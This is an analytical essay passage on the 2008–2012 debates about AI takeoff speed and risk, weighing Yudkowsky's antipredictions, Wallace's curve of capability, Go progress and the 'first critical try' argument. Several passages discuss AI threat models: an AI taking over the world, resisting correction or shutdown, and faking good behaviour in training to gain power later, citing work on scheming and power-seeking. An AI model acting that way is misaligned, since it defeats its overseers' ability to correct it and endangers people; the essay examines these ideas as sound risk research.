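Another reader gave him a fairly direct answer. The reader said that people who expected a singularity usually expected it either within a few years of the first smarter-than-human AI or before some date such as 2100. If either deadline passed without a singularity, they would have to revise or abandon their view. An AI at or slightly above human intelligence would count against a hard takeoff if it did not go on to improve itself much further.

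Kruel was not satisfied. To him this sounded like a prediction that the world will end within a few years of astronomers spotting an antimatter asteroid on its way to Earth. He asked what would have to happen before such an AI could exist, and how anyone could revise a risk estimate without knowing when the risk would stop being imminent. He also quoted Yudkowsky, who had said he had "no logical way of knowing" the timescales and was reluctant to make up an answer. The other reader admitted not knowing enough about AI to say more and hoped someone better informed would step in.

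The answer was better than Kruel allowed, because it identifies an outcome that would contradict the hard-takeoff view, and it doesn't need a date to do so. The asteroid forecast would also be a good one if the asteroid were real, since it specifies exactly what to expect and when. But Kruel was right that the answer gave him nothing to check in the meantime. The test begins only when somebody has built an AI as capable as a person, and by the Institute's own account, people may no longer be able to react at that point. The answer also leaves "human intelligence" undefined, and a program can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

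### Wallace's rival law

Russell Wallace offered a rival theory instead of asking for evidence. He worked on AI, and had once believed in a hard takeoff and tried to build a Friendly AI. In November 2010 he proposed on LessWrong that each doubling of resources tends to bring about the same gain, a pattern he called the curve of capability.

He began with his own computers. In the late 1980s he had added half a megabyte of memory to one, and a few months before writing he had added 2,048 megabytes to another. The second upgrade was about four thousand times as large, but both doubled the machine's memory and helped about equally. Similarly, doubling the power of a chess computer adds roughly the same number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. A program that takes two years to write can do noticeably more than one that takes a year, but nobody would notice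 the effect of one extra day.

If this is a general law, an AI that improves itself must keep doubling its resources to keep making the same progress, so it should not pull far ahead of everyone else. Wallace knew of one great exception. Human ancestors' brains had only about tripled in size over five or six million years, yet they went from almost no symbolic thought to mastery of the world. He explained that apes already had excellent brains for seeing, moving and dealing with one another, and lacked only the ability to use symbols, so filling that one gap made an enormous difference. He saw no such gap in computing, where people had worked on every even slightly promising path. Yudkowsky replied that Wallace had merely asserted that this was the only jump of its kind, and that an AI that could rewrite its own code might be another.

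Other readers pointed out that the law depended on how Wallace measured the gain. The same results can look like steady progress when measured in Elo points but accelerating progress when measured in odds of winning. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one in favour of the stronger player. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, it also multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.4, so ten doublings turn an even match into odds of more than thirty to one.

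A reader called Perplexed noticed a related ambiguity, which was that "the same gain" could mean the same amount or the same percentage. Wallace said he meant a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which is the percentage version. Capability is then proportional to R^p, where R is resources and p is the slope of the line. If an AI uses its capability to acquire more resources, then dR/dt = kR^p, and each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before.

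When p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is the steady exponential growth Wallace expected. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. When p is 1.5, each takes 29% less time, so if the first takes a year, any number of doublings will fit into 41 months. In Yudkowsky's example, where chips are designed by researchers who speed up along with them, p is 2. A straight line therefore does not rule out a hard takeoff, because the outcome depends on how steep the line is. Wallace's clearest example was chip design, where he thought doubling the input doubled the output, which puts p at exactly 1, the border between slowing and explosive growth.

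#### Whose theory was falsifiable?

Wallace said his theory was "clearly falsifiable" and asked Yudkowsky whether any evidence could change his mind or whether foom was a matter of "absolute, unshakable faith". Perplexed put the same question to Wallace in a friendlier way, asking how the world would look different if Wallace was right.

Wallace answered that some existing technologies, such as programming tools and chip-design software, already helped to improve themselves. If he was wrong, at least some of these should show sustained growth faster than exponential. He predicted that none would, and so far none had.

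This was the sort of test Hanson had asked for, safe and based on plenty of existing data, but it had the same weakness as the record of Moore's law. As one reader pointed out, Intel's new CPUs still required work by human designers, and people who believed in foom expected no explosion while human brains still limited the pace.

Steady growth was still weak evidence, though. A reader who worked on chip-design software reported that its running time was already a major bottleneck in designing the next generation of computers. If so, faster chips were already speeding up chip design, and growth had stayed exponential anyway. Another reader suggested finding out how much of current research was held up by human thinking. This would have been worth measuring, because each side's expectations depended on it and the measurement didn't require building anything dangerous.

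Wedrifid proposed a more decisive case, in which new chips themselves invented new design software and techniques. Wallace predicted that growth would stay on his curve even then, while wedrifid predicted that everyone would be dead shortly afterwards. When Wallace asked whether "in situation X, the world will end" was the theory's only prediction, wedrifid called the question disingenuous, because naming the most important prediction did not rule out others. The prediction was falsifiable, but Wallace complained that it gave him nothing to look for beforehand. Kruel made the same complaint about the asteroid.

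Wallace's own theory could also escape refutation. A reader, JoshuaZ, objected that better methods often achieve much more than better hardware. In 1977, cryptographers challenged the public to find the two prime factors of a 129-digit number. By one estimate, faster computers alone would have taken centuries, but new algorithms helped volunteers factor it in 1994. Wallace replied that an improvement in one task helps only as much as that task matters to the whole job. If calculation takes 5% of a project's time, even instant calculation saves only that 5%. Another reader, Jordan, complained that Wallace could always find a larger job of which the solved problem was only 5%, and called this a moving goalpost.

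Wallace then said what would refute him. One example was a practical method for quickly solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check, which would follow from a constructive proof that P = NP. This was a real commitment, but it carried little risk because Wallace shared the usual view that no such method exists.

### Go as a test of the critics

The critics also made claims about what AI could and couldn't do, and several could be tested against its performance at the board game Go. In the thread about Goertzel's essay, Kruel cited Go as a simple, well-understood problem at which AI still performed "awfully". Wallace thought Go programs were making steady progress. In the 1990s some of them had gained nothing from faster computers, but a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, judged moves by playing out large numbers of games from each position. He wrote that with this method Go had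 joined chess on the curve of capability.

Readers of Wallace's post also discussed a 1997 poll of Go programmers. One reader, gwern, worked out that the median forecast for a program as strong as the world champion was 2050, and personally expected one by 2030.

According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the best Go program of 1997 won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who gave it an eleven-stone handicap. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, one beat Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles, by four games to one.

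So Kruel was right that the programs of 2010 were weak, but their weakness was a poor guide to how long they would stay that way. Wallace's case is less simple, because his law relates strength to resources rather than to time. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee, combined tree search with neural networks and ran on a great deal of hardware. A sudden rise in strength doesn't refute the law if resources also rose suddenly. A proper test would compare how much strength each doubling of computing power added before and after the new method arrived.

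But the example shows how little the law rules out. Wallace's own history of Go includes a new method that changed how much programs could gain from extra computing power, and AlphaGo introduced another. If new methods can shift the whole curve, the curve doesn't limit what an AI could gain by finding them, and a self-improving AI would look for such methods.

Progress in chess was more gradual. Slate Star Codex reported the researcher Katja Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. People could therefore cite chess to support an expectation of gradual progress, or Go to support an expectation of jumps. Neither game involves a program redesigning itself, so they are better evidence about how fast AI can pass people at one task than about foom.

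### Karnofsky asks for achievements

When GiveWell interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, Holden Karnofsky wanted a different sort of evidence. He already agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence and that a Friendly one would be enormously valuable, but he doubted whether the staff could do anything about it. He had to decide what to tell the Institute's existing donors, so he asked, in stock market terms, whether it was a "hold" or a "sell".

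Karnofsky said he had seen few really conclusive answers to the Institute's arguments. But that might have been because the people best able to answer them were ignoring them. He therefore looked for signs that the staff had rare insight or ability, and found little that he would call impressive, meaning something that many people had tried to do and few had managed. He suggested patents, publications and products that could succeed commercially. Trying for these would also make the staff answerable to something besides their own intuitions. (He returned to the lack of outside feedback in his 2012 critique.)

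The Institute mostly agreed with Karnofsky. It called his view "a fair perspective as an outsider" and said it was working to prove itself. Its researchers were trying to publish in academic journals. Its president, Michael Vassar, wanted to bring experts together to make sense of the research on popular but confusing subjects such as diet, partly to show that making sense of the world is a skill. The staff also explained why they had so little to show. Yudkowsky, for instance, had been creating a programming language called Flare that might have impressed people, but dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem to solve. Karnofsky understood this but said he would still wait for the achievements.

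Karnofsky and the Institute disagreed about patents and products. The Institute wanted somebody to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, so it thought publishing discoveries generally useful for building AI could be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested it stick to "benign areas, such as speech recognition and language translation". The Institute was not persuaded, though it said it might change its mind.

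The Institute's caution on this point looks more reasonable now than it probably did then. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer as a way of translating text, and it became the design behind today's large language models. A discovery that is harmless in its original product can still help people build much more powerful systems.

However, secrecy also kept outsiders from judging the Institute by its work on AI. If the Institute would have kept quiet about its best work in any case, its silence did not show whether such work existed. Most small groups that hope to solve a very hard problem don't have rare insights into it, and an outsider had no reason to think this one was different. Vassar's project on diet was a sensible response to this problem, because success there would have shown ability without revealing anything about AI.

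Even a great success of that kind would have been little evidence of whether AI would improve suddenly or have bad goals. It would have given people a reason to listen to the Institute's warnings, but somebody would still have had to examine the case for each claim. Likewise, if the Institute's staff had been hopeless at research, donors would have had a good reason not to give, but the danger from AI would have been the same.

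Competence mattered a great deal to Karnofsky's decision, because a donor needs the warning to be true and the charity to be able to help. Some people had told him he could skip the second condition, because even a minute chance of saving the world would be worth paying for. He called this a "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward that you can't quite rule out. The Institute's staff told him they did not accept the argument either.

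## The defence that the Institute's claims needed little evidence

The Institute's staff did not want people to donate because of a tiny chance of saving the world, so they needed reasons to think the danger was fairly likely. When people asked for evidence, Yudkowsky's most ambitious answer was that several of his claims needed almost none. He thought these claims sounded like bold forecasts only because human experience had taught people to expect something oddly specific.

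Hanson had just complained that nobody had vetted Yudkowsky's concepts. On 9 December 2008, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a follow-up to *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky described what he relied on instead when he had no vetted concepts.

### Forecasts that only sound bold

When a new lottery was starting in Australia, a reporter asked a man in the street what he thought his odds of winning were. "Fifty-fifty," he said, because he would either win or not. He gave equal weight to winning and not winning, when he should have given equal weight to every combination of balls. If a lottery draws six balls from 45, only one of the 8,145,060 combinations wins. You could very safely tell him that he won't win, although he might demand to know how you can be so sure.

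Yudkowsky used the term "antiprediction" for a claim that sounds startling but is close to what you would say if you knew almost nothing and spread your belief evenly over the possibilities. He gave the example of aliens on television, who tend to have two arms, two legs and a sense of humour. In Yudkowsky's view, someone who says that real aliens won't have a sense of humour is only declining to assume that a human trait is universal, even though the claim seems to require inside knowledge.

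He used the same idea in August 2010, when LessWrong readers were arguing about Kruel's doubts. One reader had asked whether each step in the Institute's long argument was certain enough to make the whole argument nearly certain. Yudkowsky replied that the key predictions were generally antipredictions, and that the long arguments were meant to counter other people's mistaken expectations. By "Fast AI" he meant only that most possible artificial minds were unlikely to run at human speed. Slow minds that never sped up could be ignored, so his concern was the fast ones. By "UnFriendly AI" he meant that most possible artificial minds were unFriendly, and that most of the methods people would naturally think of for building a Friendly one would fail.

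Other defenders also used the word "antiprediction" in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* One applied it to the claim that the future would not be Friendly unless somebody specifically made it so, even if AI arrived slowly. Another applied it to the claim that machines could be far more intelligent than people, arguing that it would be an amazing coincidence if human intelligence could not be drastically improved.

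The idea applies best to the claim about human intelligence. The rival view puts the limit of intelligence almost exactly at the level humans happened to evolve, and hardly any prior distribution would give that one level much probability. There was also some direct evidence by then. Another commenter pointed out that the chess program Rybka was rated 3265, while Garry Kasparov's peak rating was 2851.

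LessWrong's wiki defines an antiprediction more carefully, making it conditional on ignorance. If we are strongly ignorant of how long some process takes, on a logarithmic scale from nanoseconds to centuries, then it is very unlikely to take one to three years. There are about 18.5 powers of ten between a nanosecond and a century, and one to three years covers roughly half of one, so the chance is under 3%. But if we learn that the process is building a hospital, one to three years becomes a sensible guess. An antiprediction is therefore a good answer to someone who has no reason for their expectations, but a much weaker one to someone like Hanson, who thought he had relevant data.

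### Several routes to one outcome

Yudkowsky also argued that a hard takeoff could happen in more than one way. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who noticed that lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money, or out of jealousy, or for revenge. A claim that at least one of several things is true is more probable than a claim that all of them are, even though listing alternatives sounds weak.

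Yudkowsky compressed his own case into three slogans, each short enough for a T-shirt. The first was "What happens to Moore's law if computers are doing the research?" The second was that if humans are so similar to chimpanzees in brain design and so much more powerful, the upward slope must be steep. The third was that if human brains are only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much computing power. He used the slogans as a check, because an argument that still makes sense at that length probably doesn't need all its details to be right. He did not find them convincing by themselves. He added that you could imagine only one of the three being true and being enough to cause a hard takeoff.

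How much this helps depends on whether the routes are independent. If each of the three has an independent 30% chance of leading to a hard takeoff, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But suppose all three work only if AI avoids steeply diminishing returns near the human level, and the chance that it does is 40%. If it does, each route has an independent 75% chance of working. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 39%. Adding more routes that depend on the same condition can never raise it above 40%.

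Yudkowsky's routes seem to share an assumption of this kind, and two of the slogans start from the same comparison with chimpanzees. One reader questioned the hardware slogan by pointing out that bottlenose dolphins have about twice the brain volume of other dolphins but aren't massively more powerful.

Even truly independent routes would support only the claim about takeoff. The Institute's conclusion also depended on its claims about goals, which had to be true as well.

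### Three tests of confidence

Yudkowsky ended the post with three tests he used to judge how strong his predictions were. First, he asked himself what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it. Second, he asked how worried he was that he would someday have to write an excuse for why the thing had happened anyway. If he wasn't worried, he evidently believed the prediction as an ordinary fact and wasn't just arguing for it. He accepted a $10 bet from a reader in the same thread. Third, he imagined that Nature ignored his clever analysis and said "So what?" If he would be as indignant as if Mars had started going round the Sun in squares, he must have an extremely strong argument, and he should be able to say what it was.

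The first test is a good one, and is much the same as what the critics were asking of him. The other two measure how confident someone feels, and people can feel very confident about things that are false. Yudkowsky's own post contains an example. As a milder alternative to the square orbit, he imagined waking up to find banks charging negative interest on loans. A reader replied that this had already happened, at least briefly, and linked to that week's market news. In fact, investors had accepted a yield slightly below zero on short-term American government debt, but in 2019 Denmark's Jyske Bank did offer a mortgage at minus 0.5%.

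### Between a week and a century

One of Yudkowsky's antipredictions was that an AI might go from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. He pointed out that a week is about 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals, each roughly the shortest time that is meaningful in current physics. On a scale from the Planck interval to the age of the universe, he saw nothing special about the speed at which humans live.

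He then counted the steps a computer would take one after another. At 2 billion steps a second, 10¹⁵ steps take about 5.8 days and 10¹⁹ take about 158 years. He thought any AI that took off would probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the region between them "isn't all that wide a target". An AI that needed more than a century would lose to a faster one, which left only takeoffs of less than a week. He admitted this was a pretty naive version of the argument.

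Whether Yudkowsky's window is wide depends on the range of takeoff durations it is compared with. The window covers four powers of ten. About 61 powers of ten separate the Planck time from the age of the universe, and if you spread your belief evenly over them, the window gets about 7% of it. But if you think a takeoff would last somewhere between an hour and ten thousand years, the range is only about eight powers of ten, and the window gets half.

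| Belief spread evenly over | Under 5.8 days | 5.8 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten, from the Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Powers of ten, from one computer step to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Powers of ten, from one hour to 10,000 years | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| Years, from zero to 10,000 | under 0.001% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

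The first row absurdly puts more than half of the total belief on takeoffs that finish before the computer has completed a single step. The second row removes those, but still allows an AI to transform itself in a millionth of a second. An hour seems a more sensible lower limit, since the process includes writing and testing new programs, but it is only a guess. The last row treats every year as equally likely, which makes a takeoff of several centuries almost certain. Treating each power of ten as equally likely is usually better when you don't even know roughly how long something will take, but that is still an assumption, and it doesn't follow from ignorance alone.

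The lottery player does not face this difficulty, because the organisers design the draw to give every ball the same chance, so there is a right way to divide up the possibilities. Nobody knows of a similar process that makes any set of takeoff scenarios equally likely.

Phil Goetz, a frequent commenter on Overcoming Bias, made this objection during the debate. Yudkowsky had written that only a narrow range of curves would allow a smooth, slow takeoff. Goetz replied that this claim implied a probability distribution over the possible curves, and suggested that presenting that distribution would be "an excellent place to start". Yudkowsky told readers that he was not responding to Goetz.

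When LessWrong reran the post in 2012, a reader observed that "less than a week or more than a century" was an antiprediction, but that "less than a week" alone would take a bit of evidence. Yudkowsky preferred "less than a week" because he thought the fastest AI would win. If each of ten AIs has a 27% chance of taking off within six days, as in the third row, the chance that at least one does is about 96%, but only if their chances are independent. AIs built at about the same time, with similar methods and chips, would probably be mostly fast or mostly slow. A head start matters too, since an AI that takes three years will finish before one that takes six days if it begins four years earlier.

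Hanson was not persuaded by the appeal to Planck intervals. In a reply of 10 December, which he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, he compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He accepted that evolution had probably left plenty of room to improve on the brain's design, but he did not think this indicated how easy it would be to find many powerful improvements quickly.

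The next day Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He repeated that the range from a week to a century was a narrow window, but added that his core argument did not require a takeoff of one week. Two years, or about 10¹⁷ steps, would do just as well. On a scale of powers of ten, that is near the middle of the window he had called too small to hit. He could concede this because he thought two years might still be too fast for people to stop an AI that its makers kept secret. That may be so, but it is a claim about secrecy and human institutions, and it does not follow from a near-even spread of belief over timescales.

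### What "most possible minds" means

The claim that "most possible minds are unFriendly" raises the same problem in a worse form, because it isn't clear what to count. According to *Artificial Fun* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy showed that the set of possible mind designs is infinite but countable, so they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The designs on such an endless list can't all be equally likely, because their probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1.

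You also can't settle the matter by going down the list and seeing which kind is more common, because the answer depends on the order of the list. Half of the whole numbers are even in their usual order. If you rearrange them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, only a third are even, though the list still includes every number. If there are infinitely many Friendly minds and infinitely many unFriendly ones, reordering them can likewise produce any proportion.

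One common solution is to give shorter programs more weight, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's share. This strongly favours the Institute's case, because if human values take a thousand more bits to write down than some simpler goal, minds with human values get a share smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But this weighting describes a machine that produces programs by tossing coins. In *Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) recalled that people around the Institute liked to talk about a "random mind" plucked from the space of minds. He agreed that such a mind quite possibly wouldn't care about people, but argued that a mind which humans had engineered and taught would not be random, and neither would its descendants.

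Readers of Yudkowsky's original post had run into this issue when discussing humour. The commenter CarlShuman thought it reasonable to expect some human traits in new kinds of minds, because traits that are useful to many minds will be common. Rhyme, for example, may look like a human oddity, but it makes information easier to remember. Another reader replied that humour would be useless to a mind with no social life. They were now discussing how minds arise and what they need, which is much more helpful for predicting aliens than the volume of all possible minds.

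#### Minds that are neither

A second difficulty is that a mind can fail to be Friendly without being dangerous. A reader told Yudkowsky in 2010 that most possible artificial minds were neither Friendly nor unFriendly, unless he used a very strict definition of "mind". When Yudkowsky said in 2012 that unFriendly AI meant the whole class of non-Friendly utility functions (rules that score outcomes), another reader similarly objected that most computable functions don't refer to the real world at all, so a program could maximise one without having any reason to interfere with us.

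Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that nobody would bother to build such a program, and that useful AIs will have goals about the world. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it can no longer rely on the antiprediction. If they rule out the harmless minds by considering what engineers would bother to build, they also have to consider it when estimating how many of the remaining minds are harmful.

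Later writers have had the same problem. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish which objectives people will choose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines why sceptics remain unconvinced by arguments from misalignment to catastrophe, compares several definitions of misalignment. All of them involve goals or behaviour that people don't intend or want, so they cover an AI that prefers to write overly long emails as well as one that wants to kill everyone.

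#### The defenders' best reply

The strongest answer to the objection that nobody picks minds at random was already in Yudkowsky's 2010 comment about unFriendly AI, where he said that most intuitive methods of building a Friendly AI would fail. Engineers do have a goal in mind, but that helps only if they can specify it and tell whether they have achieved it. If they train an AI to make people smile, they may get one that prefers pictures of smiling faces. The objection therefore fails if most of the minds that engineers might produce while trying to make a Friendly AI, and believing they had succeeded, are unFriendly.

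Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes an argument along these lines about AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Carlsmith counts only models that perform well in training, and notes that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas the alternatives require fairly specific goals. He concedes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and needs a proper measure, and that "count" is a loose approximation. A "strict" version of the argument assumes that training picks among the successful models as if at random. Carlsmith puts more weight on a version that does not infer the probability of schemers directly from their number.

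This is a much better argument than the one about random minds, but it needs more evidence. It depends on whether engineers' methods tend to miss their target, and whether the engineers notice when that happens. Nobody could work that out from the size of mind-space, but you could learn something about it by building weaker AIs and seeing what goes wrong.

### Possible or likely?

One commenter on the 2008 post, whom others called Phil, thought the whole debate had gone wrong. He said that people kept telling Yudkowsky that outcomes other than foom were possible, and that Yudkowsky kept answering that foom was possible, then seemed to treat his arguments as proof that it was inevitable. Phil saw the same pattern in the discussion of speed. Critics said that the rise to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and Yudkowsky replied that AI must *eventually* improve much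 faster than that, which is compatible with the critics' claim.

Hanson evidently replied that this was worth addressing. He had put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world and killing or enslaving everyone at under 1%, and he added that even a 1% risk was serious. Both men therefore agreed that it could happen but disagreed about how likely it was, and the antiprediction was needed mainly to settle that disagreement.

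Goertzel broadened the complaint in his 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea", which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. He wrote that pointing out a frightening possibility was very different from arguing that it was likely. In the 2015 review, he found the same fault in Bostrom, who had written that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue goals such as acquiring resources. Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of them or 0.01%, and thought nobody knew enough to give even a rough number.

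Yudkowsky's best defence on this point came in 2012, when he replied to a LessWrong reader who had told the Institute that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He said that a claim can have enormous consequences without being improbable. Standard physics implies that carbon dioxide traps heat, so we should expect global warming, however alarming it is. He suggested asking which well-supported belief would have to be wrong for a claim to be true. If an AI appeared as early as 2025, improved itself and ended the world, no established scientific belief would have to change.

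He was right that the size of a disaster is no reason to think it unlikely, and anyone who dismissed the Institute because its warnings sounded like science fiction had made that mistake. But the comparison with global warming supports his argument less than it seems to. Physicists can calculate roughly how much heat a given amount of carbon dioxide will trap, and they measured its effect on infrared light in the laboratory long before anyone observed the climate changing. The Institute had no such calculation for AI takeoffs or goals. A claim that contradicts nothing we know may have a probability of 90% or 1%, so Yudkowsky and Hanson could both have accepted his test and still disagreed as much as before.

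## The reply that the first critical try allows no safe experiment

The most direct test of the Institute's warning would put the planet at risk, unlike measuring how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light. In August 2010, wedrifid made this point by asking Kruel who would be insane enough to run such a test. In wedrifid's view, Kruel could fairly ask for evidence that minds more intelligent than humans were possible, but he was not entitled to an observation of one and would have to check that the argument was well grounded in known physics, then examine its internal logic.

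Unlike the appeal to antipredictions, this defence holds even if the Institute's claims need a great deal of evidence, because nobody could safely collect the most direct kind.

### An old argument with a newer name

The phrase "first critical try" came after the debate, and became the usual name for the argument after Yudkowsky used it in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that he posted in June 2022. The argument itself dates back to at least 2002, when Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom noted that people had learned to cope with car accidents, poisonous foods and epidemics by trial and error, and argued that this could not work for existential risks: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." One of his examples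 was a superintelligent AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom's statement is true of the disaster itself almost by definition, but it doesn't cover smaller accidents or near misses. For example, governments could learn from a false alarm of nuclear attack, even though nobody could learn from a nuclear war that killed everyone.

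Six years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) included a chapter by Yudkowsky that applied the idea to AI at length. Yudkowsky wrote that AI was probably the hardest of the book's risks to discuss. Insurers' statistics can give a small yearly probability for an asteroid strike, and a well-confirmed physical theory can rule out some imagined accidents in physics laboratories, but nothing similar existed for AI. He thought this made an AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less". He was right in the sense that nobody could set a low upper limit on the risk. But missing statistics don't make a disaster more probable; they only make it harder to rule out either a high probability or a low one.

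The chapter also used wording close to the later phrase "first critical try". Yudkowsky thought the first AI to pass some threshold might determine everything that followed, in which case somebody had to get Friendly AI right "on the first try", before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

He also applied the same thought to himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay from September 2008, he described a problem whose difficulty "is not matched to your skills" and which nobody can negotiate with. In the comments, one reader imagined somebody who spends a lifetime thinking about the Great American Novel before writing any of it. Novelists usually improve by writing bad drafts. Another reader replied that thinking first sounds a lot better when you remember that a bad novel could destroy the world.

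On 3 December 2008, the day Hanson published *Test Near, Apply Far*, Yudkowsky made the point more solemnly in a post that the two later reprinted. He called making it safely into the future an "adult problem" and wrote that one mistake on such problems can mean instant death, so people could not take chances and rely on luck and later correction. He does not seem to have meant this as an answer to Hanson, but it was the obvious reply to Hanson's proposal that people try new ideas where mistakes would show, because Yudkowsky was describing a case where people would have no chance to learn from the mistake that mattered.

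By March 2012 the argument had become part of the Institute's method. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) introduced a series of posts on strategy by explaining that people can't "try" several intelligence explosions and see which works best, so they would have to predict how the future would go.

### Which premise needs a hard takeoff?

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

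1. At some level of power, an AI's failure becomes irreversible, because people can no longer correct the AI or switch it off.
2. The way an AI behaves below that level may not carry over to the way it behaves above it.
3. So the decisive test is the first use of an AI above that level, and if it goes badly nobody can repeat it.

An essay that IEET published rejects the first premise. According to the essay, people are not powerful enough to create a weapon that could annihilate humanity, but they are capable enough to recover from their design errors. People have recovered from every engineering disaster so far, but an AI, unlike a collapsed bridge or a crashed aircraft, might try to prevent people from fixing it.

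The first premise doesn't require a hard takeoff. An AI that took twenty years to gain control of a country's power stations, banks and weapons might be as hard to remove as one that did it in a week.

It is the second premise that leans on a hard takeoff. Suppose a laboratory needs thirteen weeks to find a fault in its AI and fix it. If the AI's ability doubles once a year, it will be about 19% more able by the time the fix is ready, and the tests will probably still apply. If its ability doubles every week, it will be about 8,000 times as able, and there is little reason to expect the old tests to mean much. (Nobody has a scale on which "8,000 times as able" is a precise statement, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on one.)

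One reader of Muehlhauser's post made a similar distinction. This reader, who knew the researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was more worried about AI than they were, objected that Friendly AI "relies on getting the theory right, with no opportunity to test it". The reader preferred to push dangerous projects towards "Oracle AIs", which would only answer questions and which people could use for experiments if takeoff happened at a medium speed. Another commenter accepted that the experiments might work but worried about what others would do in the meantime. This commenter said it was a short step from an Oracle to an unFriendly AI, and asked who would stop other people from taking that step once they knew how to build an Oracle.

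A slow takeoff would weaken the argument a good deal, but it would not completely remove the second premise, because the Institute also warned that an unsafe AI might fake good behaviour while it was weak. The AI could abruptly stop pretending even if its ability had grown by only a few per cent since the last test.

The most direct challenge to the second premise came in a 2023 post, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. In it, the AI researcher Quintin Pope predicted that future advances would resemble past ones and would not completely break existing methods of alignment, or making an AI do what its developers intend. He regarded most of the problems that new capabilities might cause as "ordinary engineering challenges", and observed that progress towards general AI had been fast but smooth. Smooth progress is a good reason to expect that each new system will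 be close to one that people have already tested. But it doesn't rule out a threshold, just as water in a kettle warms quite steadily until it boils.

### A reactor at 1.0006

Yudkowsky's favourite example of such a threshold was a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. The reaction dies away if k is slightly below 1 and grows exponentially if k is slightly above 1.

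In the passage about adult problems, he used this to argue that people can't count on having time to react. He wrote that if an accident makes a sphere of plutonium "prompt critical", neutron output can double in a tenth of a second even when k is only 1.0006. That could blow the top off a reactor before anyone could respond.

The figure is easy to check. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning that they come out at the moment the atom splits, and a reaction is prompt critical when these alone are enough to keep it growing. According to a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), power grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a time T = l/δk, where l is the average time from one generation of neutrons to the next and δk is the amount by which k exceeds 1. The physics page *Nuclear Reactions* puts l at roughly 100 microseconds in a reactor with a moderator, a material that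 slows the neutrons down. With δk at 0.0006, T is 0.0001/0.0006, or about 0.17 seconds, and the doubling time is 0.69 times that, or 0.12 seconds.

Yudkowsky's number is therefore right for a reactor with a moderator but wrong for a bare sphere of plutonium, which has none. With the 100 nanoseconds that *Nuclear Reactions* gives for a fast reactor, output would double in about a ten-thousandth of a second, so his example understates how fast it would grow.

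He took the figure 1.0006 from Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran under the stands of a university sports ground in December 1942. It was the pile's multiplication factor, and at that level the radioactivity doubled only every two minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describes how Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes before shutting it down. In that time its radioactivity doubled fourteen times, a 16,000-fold increase.

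The same k gave a doubling time a thousand times longer because about 0.65% of the neutrons come out an average of several seconds late. Without the late neutrons, the pile's multiplication factor would have been 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, and the reaction would have died out. The reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived, so Fermi had plenty of time. If he had raised k by another 0.65 percentage points or so, the prompt neutrons would have sustained the reaction by themselves, and the doubling time would have fallen from two minutes to a fraction of a second.

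The example supports both premises. A pile that crosses the second threshold can destroy itself before anyone pushes the control rods back in, and someone who had experimented only with small heaps of uranium would have seen nothing like it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* attributes Fermi's safety to his understanding. He had few of the precautions that people now expect of a reactor, but he said beforehand which movement of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off.

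But Fermi got some of that understanding from experiments. His team had built a series of smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction, to measure how well different arrangements of uranium and graphite multiplied neutrons. As they stacked the final pile, they kept counting neutrons and used the counts to predict the layer at which it would go critical. The small piles did not behave like the big one, but they provided the numbers Fermi needed to predict its behavior. This is a very good example of what Hanson meant by testing near and applying far.

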